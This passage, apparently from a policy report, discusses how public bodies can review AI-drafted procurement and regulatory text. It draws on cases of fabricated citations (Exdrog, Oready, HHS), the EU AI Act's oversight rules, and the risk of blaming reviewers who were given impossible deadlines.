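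Product-code labels for past purchases or summaries of old tenders can meet these conditions. The requirements for taking part in a tender, the weights of the award criteria and the required forms of proof do not meet them, because one bad clause can exclude a qualified bidder or change the winner. An office can still sample such clauses after a full review to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss.

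*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem for lawyers. The American Bar Association's ethics Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to verify AI output less thoroughly if earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on it. A lawyer who has no failure rates for the tool and task lacks that basis, and must either check everything or accept a considerable risk. Earlier experience can also mislead, because a model's performance may change even when its name and version number do not.

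High stakes make it very difficult to show that an AI model needs no checking. If a published error takes up 100 hours instead of 10, the threshold in Lijo's model falls from 0.85% to about 0.08%. The office would have to check about 3,600 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the AI model's error rate was that low. Few towns will ever issue that many comparable tenders, and the supplier would probably replace the AI model before they did.

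### A software company that doubled its output

Procurement offices have not yet published figures on how review changes when AI increases their output, but a software company has. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They submit each change as a "pull request", which colleagues normally read before it becomes part of the product.

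Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

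These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests had tripled. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, mostly because there were more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before.

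He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of changes afterwards, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These findings count in favour of lighter review, but the measures miss many faults, and the researchers do not rule out hidden costs. Even with more automated review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than comparable changes by the same developers.

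A developer survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), likewise found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulties of higher volume. Of the respondents who described how they handle AI comments on code, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid, so automated review adds some checking work.

The comparison with tenders has limits. The evidence comes from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, and He and colleagues consider its gains an upper bound. A similar decline in human review would also be more dangerous in procurement, because a town can't test or reverse a published tender as easily as programmers can test a change before accepting it and, often, reverse it within minutes. Still, the company shows how review can become less careful without anyone deciding that it should, since its official target counted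 completed changes and didn't measure how carefully people had read them.

### Scarce reviewers and queues

An office can triple its AI drafts within weeks, but training more experts takes years. Gao and colleagues found such experts too scarce to recruit for every sector. A small town may have one lawyer who knows procurement law and nobody who knows timber certification.

Delays grow long before the experts reach their limit. In the simplest queueing model, drafts arrive at random, one expert reviews them in turn, and some take much longer than others:

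average time until approval = 1 / (drafts the expert can review per week − drafts that arrive per week)

If the expert can review 10 drafts a week and 8 arrive, a draft takes half a week on average, including the wait before review. If 9 arrive, it takes a week, and if 9.5 arrive, it takes two weeks. If 11 arrive, the backlog grows by about one draft every week. Real offices can move staff around or postpone drafts, but they also face sudden peaks, such as at the end of a budget year.

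An office with a growing backlog can miss its deadlines or spend less time on each draft. A fixed schedule, such as the US Transportation Department's 30-day target for a complete draft rule, encourages the second choice. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which work may go ahead without a human reviewer. A procurement office could do the same by reserving review time before anyone generates a draft, because a draft produced today only lengthens the queue if no expert is available for three weeks.

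### Risk-based review

In risk-based review, experts spend the most time on the clauses where an error would do the most harm. Suppose 20 of the city's 100 criteria decide who may bid or who wins, and the experts have time for 100 checks. If they check every criterion once, an average of 0.2 errors remain in the 20 decisive criteria and 1 in the whole catalogue.

Alternatively, two experts could independently check each decisive criterion, which takes 40 checks. The remaining 60 checks cover 60 of the other 80 criteria, leaving 20 minor ones unread. If the two experts' misses are independent, the decisive criteria contain 0.04 residual errors on average. The whole catalogue contains 1.64 instead of 1, because 20 criteria go unchecked. This exchange is worthwhile if those 20 really are minor, but not if one of them contains a hidden condition for taking part.

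An office therefore has to sort clauses by their legal effect, which a lawyer can judge without knowing the model's error rate. Using the model's confidence or a grader's score to decide what to skip is riskier, since convincing errors often score well. An office can use such scores to give a clause higher priority, but not to exempt it from review. It also needs to check a few of the clauses sorted as minor, chosen at random, to see whether the sorting works.

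### Approved clauses and shorter documents

Offices can also reduce the number of new sentences that need checking by keeping a library of expert-approved clauses and having the model select from it and fill in the details. Suppose that checking a newly written clause takes 20 minutes for each tender, approving a clause for the library takes 60, and confirming that an approved clause fits a particular tender takes 5. After four tenders, both methods have taken 80 minutes, and every later use of the approved clause saves 15. Software can confirm that the model copied the clause exactly.

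An approved clause can still be wrong for a particular contract, and an error in a clause library reaches every tender that uses the faulty clause. Each clause therefore needs an owner, a list of the contracts it suits and a date for the next review. If the law changes, the owner has to withdraw the clause at once. Clause libraries work best for furniture, printing and other things that public bodies buy repeatedly. They help much less with an unusual purchase or a new regulation.

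The other way is to ask for less text. A model can add another ten criteria in seconds, but each one needs a source, a check and a form of proof, and bidders have to respond to all of them. Cutting a draft from 100 clauses to 50 halves the individual checks and reduces the possible pairs of clauses from 4,950 to 1,225. The buyer can start by cutting criteria that the law doesn't require and that would hardly affect the choice of supplier. If the experts don't have time to check even the shorter draft, the office can postpone the tender or run fewer tenders.

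## Legal responsibility for approved text

A public body that publishes a tender is responsible to bidders for every requirement in it, even if a consultant or a language model wrote the text. Suppose a consultant uses a model to draft a city's requirement for school desks, and an official signs it without noticing that it excludes equivalent labels. A joinery that cannot bid as a result will bring a complaint against the city. In the EU, a review body can remove the unlawful requirement or annul the award, and the joinery can claim damages.

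The city can't protect itself by showing that its staff were careful. In *Stadt Graz v Strabag* (2010), case C-314/09, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national law may not make damages for a breach of procurement rules depend on the authority's fault. The joinery still has to prove that the breach caused it a loss, which is difficult for a firm that might have lost anyway.

Whether the city can recover its own losses from the consultant depends on their contract. If the contract obliges the consultant to compare every requirement with its source, a wrong percentage is a clear breach. If it promises only professional advice, the two sides may dispute whether a competent consultant would have noticed the error. Any recovery may be partial, as when Australia's employment department got back only about a fifth of Deloitte's fee.

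The official who signed is rarely personally liable to the joinery. In Germany, for example, Article 34 of the constitution makes the state liable when officials breach their duties to others. The state can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The official may still face disciplinary action.

The procurement rulings described here concern bidders' text or checks, not buyers', but they still show how tribunals treat someone who adopts a machine's output without checking it.

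### Invented tax rulings in a Polish bid

In May 2025, a roads authority in southern Poland asked the construction firm Exdrog to explain the price and VAT rates in its offer for road maintenance. Exdrog had submitted the lowest bid, 15.5 million zloty, and responded with 280 pages of explanations, according to Notes from Poland's *Firm excluded from Polish road tender after submitting AI-generated bid* (2025). The explanations quoted two official tax rulings that supported a VAT rate of 8%.

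Mika, a competitor, could not find either ruling. Poland publishes such rulings in a free database, which held 116 from the first date Exdrog gave and 146 from the second. The quotations also looked wrong to anyone who knew the subject. The supposed ruling from 2022 relied on an item number out of date since 2020, and the other applied a code for disinfection and pest control to road maintenance.

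The case went to the National Appeal Chamber, whose entrance exam the three language models failed. The Chamber's decision (Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza, 2025) records that Exdrog disputed Mika's claims but offered no evidence that the tax rulings existed. Exdrog didn't deny using AI and argued that no rule prohibits it.

The Chamber agreed that bidders may use AI, but found that Exdrog had given false information and held that it did not matter whether a person or a program had caused the error. It ordered the authority to exclude Exdrog under a provision covering bidders who recklessly or negligently give misleading information that could significantly affect the buyer's decision. Exdrog had argued that the false passages were a tiny part of a long document, but the Chamber replied that they concerned the VAT rate and that a buyer must reject a bid with the wrong rate.

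Mika also wanted the Chamber to treat the false rulings as serious professional misconduct. The Chamber refused because that ground for exclusion requires a breach grave enough to call the firm's integrity into question, and the false rulings were most likely due to carelessness.

Exdrog would have lost even without the invented rulings. It had calculated labour at 28.10 zloty an hour, the minimum for the second half of 2024, instead of the 2025 minimum of 30.50. It had also attached no evidence for its costs. This partly explains why its chief executive told the press that the authority had to reject the bid for its low price and that the ruling did not mention AI. He spoke before the Chamber issued its written reasons, which discuss AI directly.

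The authority also faced consequences for the failed review. The Chamber annulled the authority's choice of Exdrog's offer, ordered a new evaluation and made it pay Mika 16,275 zloty, seven eighths of Mika's costs. That share also reflects other claims that Mika won, including several about a second bidder, so it doesn't show how much of the payment was due to the two missed tax rulings.

In another appeal over the same tender, the authority argued that it lacked the knowledge to decide which VAT rate was right. The Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza rejected this and held that the authority, as the body running the procedure, had to establish the correct rate. The same reasoning would probably apply to a town that publishes an AI-drafted threshold because nobody on its staff knows timber certification.

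### A bidder that relied on ChatGPT

In a German case, by contrast, the buyer made the error and the bidder's model missed it. *ChatGPT instead of an expert?*, by Dietrich and von Rauch, describes the case, which the Lower Saxony procurement tribunal decided on 28 April 2025 (VgK-14/2025). A company wanted to supply chat and voice bots under a framework agreement, a contract that sets the terms for the buyer's later orders. The company used only ChatGPT 4.5 to review the tender documents, and ChatGPT found nothing wrong.

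After losing, the company noticed that the documents did not state the maximum quantity the buyer could order, although EU case law requires this. According to Dietrich and von Rauch, the tribunal held the main complaints inadmissible because bidders have to object to recognizable errors before the submission deadline. An experienced company should have recognized this error because the Court of Justice of the European Union had settled the point in 2021.

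The company replied that it had learned of the problem only when it consulted a lawyer. The tribunal rejected this and attributed the model's mistake to the company, which had chosen to rely on the model. The company therefore lost its chance to challenge the missing quantity, although the buyer had made the original error.

Dietrich and von Rauch write for Forgent, which sells AI for tenders, and their article recommends combining specialized software with expert advice. They claim that ChatGPT is often only 50% to 70% accurate and specialized systems nearly 100%, but cite no test. The holding itself is consistent with the Polish decision, since both bodies made the firm responsible for its software's errors.

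A buyer should not count on bidders missing the deadline to challenge a faulty tender. A competitor with a better reviewer may object in time, and even after the deadline, bidders can still complain about errors that a reasonable bidder could not have recognized.

### False precedents in American bid protests

In the United States, firms that object to a federal tender or award can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Oready, LLC* (2025) concerns a small company that protested three Bureau of Indian Education tenders for a speech therapist, an occupational therapist and a school psychologist. Oready argued that the bureau's requirements, such as signed commitment letters from the proposed staff, restricted competition.

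GAO found three groups of false citations in Oready's filings:

- Some of the decisions don't exist. Oready cited two file numbers that GAO had never used.
- Others combine the name of one case with the number of another. Oready cited "JRS Staffing Services" with a number that belongs to an unrelated decision about a company called JCMS.
- The rest are real decisions with invented content. Oready claimed that GAO had upheld a protest by Kathpal Technologies over letters of intent. In fact, GAO had denied that protest, which was about past performance.

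A search for the file number would have exposed the first group, and comparing the number with the name would have exposed the second. Detecting the third requires someone to open the decision.

GAO asked Oready to explain 15 citations. The company blamed typing mistakes and manual research under tight deadlines, and did not concede that it had used AI. GAO found this unconvincing but, like the Polish Chamber, did not need to decide how the errors arose. It dismissed all three protests as an abuse of its process because Oready had repeatedly cited decisions without verifying them, even after a warning on 5 June 2025. GAO did not accept Oready's lack of a lawyer as an excuse.

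Because GAO dismissed the protest, it never decided whether the bureau's staffing requirements were lawful. If they were too strict, the false citations deprived Oready of a ruling that could have corrected the requirements.

Most firms have faced lighter consequences. Washington Technology (2025) counted nine GAO decisions since May 2025 involving invented material. In eight of them, GAO dismissed the protest for other reasons. In *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, the law firm Burr & Forman counts 12 such protests, all of which failed for reasons such as missed deadlines or weak arguments. It adds that the Court of Federal Claims, which also hears procurement disputes, has warned five litigants who had no lawyer.

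These warnings haven't stopped the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026) reports that in June 2026, GAO could not find four decisions cited by a firm seeking a cleaning contract worth up to $50 million. The firm apologized and was not sanctioned, but it lost the protest because it had not submitted a required certification. Washington Technology's *File-naming blunders doomed MAPS protest, not ambiguities* (2026) describes another protest with citations that GAO considered consistent with AI use. That firm's bid had failed because it repeatedly misnamed its files.

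### Reasoned decision-making in the United States

A federal agency that issues a rule has to explain it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court described the test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), a case about the Transportation Department's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. An action fails this test if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

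Courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't later make up for a weak preamble with better arguments. The reasons also have to be the agency's real ones. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation was contrived.

A model drafting the preamble to a rule may cite evidence that doesn't exist or doesn't support the rule, and it may supply a plausible reason that no official relied on. A search can expose an invented study, but only the people who made the decision know whether the stated reasons are theirs. They therefore have to read the preamble themselves, even if a lawyer has checked every citation.

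A false citation does not automatically make a rule unlawful. Under the Act, courts must consider whether an error was harmful, so a court could uphold a rule with plenty of sound evidence despite one false citation. The risk that a court will strike down a requirement is much greater when false sources are its only support.

### The Health Department's teen pregnancy policy

In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began requiring recipients of grants for preventing teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", which it described as understanding how a healthy body functions. Two counties and two organizations sued.

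HHS supported the idea with seven citations. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes a sworn declaration by one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, who checked them all. Two of the articles appeared to be invented. Three more were attributed to real researchers but cited to journals that had never published them, and the researchers' real articles with similar titles did not support the department's claims. One of those real articles dealt with sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions about sex. The plaintiffs didn't challenge the other two citations. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* also reports two apparently invented sources and three that could not be found in the journals named.

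The citations mattered because Congress had reserved three quarters of the money for programs with proven results and the rest for testing new approaches. HHS required body literacy in both categories, while acknowledging in its notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching it. The department therefore had little evidence that the approach belonged among the proven programs.

On 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* granted part of the plaintiffs' request and temporarily barred HHS from implementing the policy to the extent set out in his opinion (Cooper, 2026). In a passage quoted by Public Citizen, he concluded that the policy was "likely arbitrary and capricious" and criticized HHS for imposing unexplained criteria. The false citations were therefore part of a wider failure to justify the policy.

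Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but the court did not decide who or what had written the citations. The legal problem would be the same if an employee had made them up.

The decision is also provisional. Common Dreams reports that Cooper did not reinstate terminated grants worth about $67 million. The docket kept by Georgetown Law shows that the two sides were still arguing about the money in mid-September. The injunction binds the department, its employees and anyone working with the department, but does not punish the person who approved the footnotes.

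### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

American courts examine the reasons an agency gives. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, instead regulates certain AI systems and the people who supervise them. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
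- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26 requires the organization using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act requires two reviewers only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, with some exceptions.

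The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that came into force in July, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

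Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Procurement is not among them. Drafting the city's desk requirement therefore does not make an AI system high-risk, even though the text will decide who may bid, and Article 14 does not apply to the system. A city can adopt the Article 14 standard voluntarily, but its legal duty to check the tender comes from procurement law.

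A system that helps a procurement review body may be covered. The entry on justice includes AI intended to help a "judicial authority" research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to specific facts. The Act does not define "judicial authority", and review bodies differ from country to country. The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted the Polish Chamber, in *Forposta* (2012), and a German procurement tribunal, in *Bundesdruckerei* (2014), as courts that may refer questions to it. Those judgments support counting such bodies as judicial authorities, but they do not settle the question because they interpret a different law.

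If the Polish Chamber counts as a judicial authority, the two tasks in the Polish experiment could have different legal status. A system that drafts the reasons for a judgment applies law to facts, as the entry describes. A system that only extracts dates and fees from the file might qualify for an exemption in Article 6 for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people.

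Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, and general chatbots usually have no specific purpose. However, under Article 25, an organization that makes a general system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. A review body that built its own judgment-drafting tool from a general model could therefore be responsible for the tool's design as well as its supervision.

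### Disclosure rules in the UK and Canada

The UK's main rule on disclosure in tenders covers bidders' use of AI. Procurement Policy Note 017, which the government issued in 2025 for central departments and their agencies, allows buyers to ask whether a bidder used AI to prepare its offer. Its sample questions include one asking bidders to confirm that they have checked AI-written answers for accuracy. Buyers should use the replies for information and not score them. The note doesn't ban AI, but it suggests that buyers plan for extra checks and stop bidders from training AI systems on confidential tender documents.

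Canada's federal rules concentrate on the government's own actions. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when software makes or supports an administrative decision, and its requirements for notice, explanation and human involvement depend on the likely impact. The directive fits a program that ranks applicants better than one that drafts a specification. Separate government guidance advises institutions to tell people when they have used generative AI to produce content, but guidance is weaker than a directive.

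The two countries also protect different things by contract. The British note's guidance on confidential documents protects the buyer's information. The Canadian directive requires departments that use proprietary decision systems to keep the right to access and test them, which gives officials a way to investigate errors. Neither guarantees that bidders will learn that a model drafted the tender.

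The EU's AI Act comes closer to such a duty. Article 50 requires organizations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, whether or not the system is high-risk. It makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Whether a tender falls under this rule is debatable, because its main purpose is to invite bids. If it does, a city that relies on the exception needs to be able to show that the review took place.

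Disclosure doesn't make a text more accurate. A careless bidder can honestly confirm that it has "checked" 280 pages after reading them once. The disclosure question is still useful because it makes the bidder consider the issue before submitting, and because a false answer is easier to act on than silence.

A city that hires a consultant to draft tenders could require the consultant, by contract, to identify the parts written with AI, supply the source passage for each requirement, keep the original output and correct errors without charge. These terms would make it easier for the city to recover money from the consultant if a mistake led to a successful complaint, but the city would still owe bidders the same duties.

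### Records that show a real review

A signature proves that somebody approved the text, but not that anybody compared it with the sources. Oready told GAO that it had introduced peer review and verified all its references against GAO's database. GAO still found Oready's explanations unconvincing, because the citations were false.

The best evidence of a real review is a record that would have been hard to produce without one. A reviewer can write "correct" beside a requirement without checking it, but a note that section 4 of the timber guideline requires 90% for school furniture, with the passage attached, shows that the reviewer opened the right document. The original AI draft should be kept on file with the published version so that an auditor can see what the reviewer changed. An unchanged draft may have been good, but if a reviewer has changed nothing in 50 drafts, the auditor should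 examine those reviews more closely.

Logged approval times can also show whether an official checked the text. If opening a source and comparing it takes about 6 minutes, an official who approved 100 criteria in 25 minutes, or 15 seconds each, cannot have made all the checks that the signature attests to. Long times are weaker evidence that the official did check, because an official may leave a document open during lunch.

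An office can test its records by asking a second person to follow the notes for a few randomly chosen approved items back to the sources. If the notes lead to the wrong passage, the first review was probably superficial. A reviewer's written reasons are weaker evidence of a careful review than they used to be because the reviewer can ask a model to write them. Results from tests with planted errors are harder to fake if the reviewer doesn't know where the errors are.

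EU law already requires some of this evidence. Article 84 of the procurement directive requires buyers to keep enough documentation to justify their decisions at every stage, including the preparation of the tender documents, for at least three years after the award. The AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, so an office that applied that minimum to its drafts could delete them long before the procurement file's retention period ends. The US Transportation Department's seven-day limit on keeping prompts and outputs would be far too short for a European tender unless staff moved the relevant drafts into the file.

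Lawyers may worry that a detailed record will help a losing bidder, and it could if it shows, for example, that a specialist objected to a requirement and the authority published the requirement anyway. But a sparse record is also a risk, because the authority may have no evidence for its reasons. In the Polish case, the authority denied many of the claims about the second bidder without submitting evidence, and it lost on those claims too.

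### Blame without control

Critics object that naming a human reviewer protects everyone except the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the people who chose it.

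Ben Green applied a similar argument to governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies can therefore make a faulty system look safe and shift responsibility away from the agencies and vendors behind it. Green wants agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt a system.

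The rulings only partly support the objection. The Polish Chamber excluded a company, GAO dismissed a company's protests, and the American judge restrained a department. None of them punished an individual reviewer. But the rulings provide little evidence of what happens inside an organization, where a manager can blame the person who signed, and that person may have no way to prove that the deadline was impossible.

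Suppose a city gives its lawyer two hours to approve a catalogue of 100 criteria. At 6 minutes per check, the lawyer can compare 20 criteria with their sources. If the form offers only the sentence "I have reviewed this document", the lawyer has to either refuse to sign or take responsibility for the 80 criteria that nobody has checked. The attorneys at the Los Angeles court are in a similar position.

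The law gives limited help to reviewers facing impossible deadlines. Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't mention time, although such a deadline is hard to reconcile with the duty to give overseers "support". Article 26 also doesn't apply to tender drafting.

A more precise sign-off would be fairer. The lawyer could certify the 20 criteria and list the other 80 as unchecked. A manager who wants to publish anyway would have to sign for those 80 and for the decision to allow only two hours. This places responsibility with the person who could have extended the deadline, and may persuade the manager to extend it. Reviewers could abuse this by certifying very little, but the list of unchecked items would make that visible.

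The city should keep a named reviewer, because somebody has to be able to stop an unlawful tender and colleagues need to know who that is. A reviewer has real control over the text if they can refuse approval, call in a specialist and report an impossible deadline to someone above the project manager. If the city grants none of these powers, it should name the manager as the responsible person and not describe the lawyer's signature as expert review.
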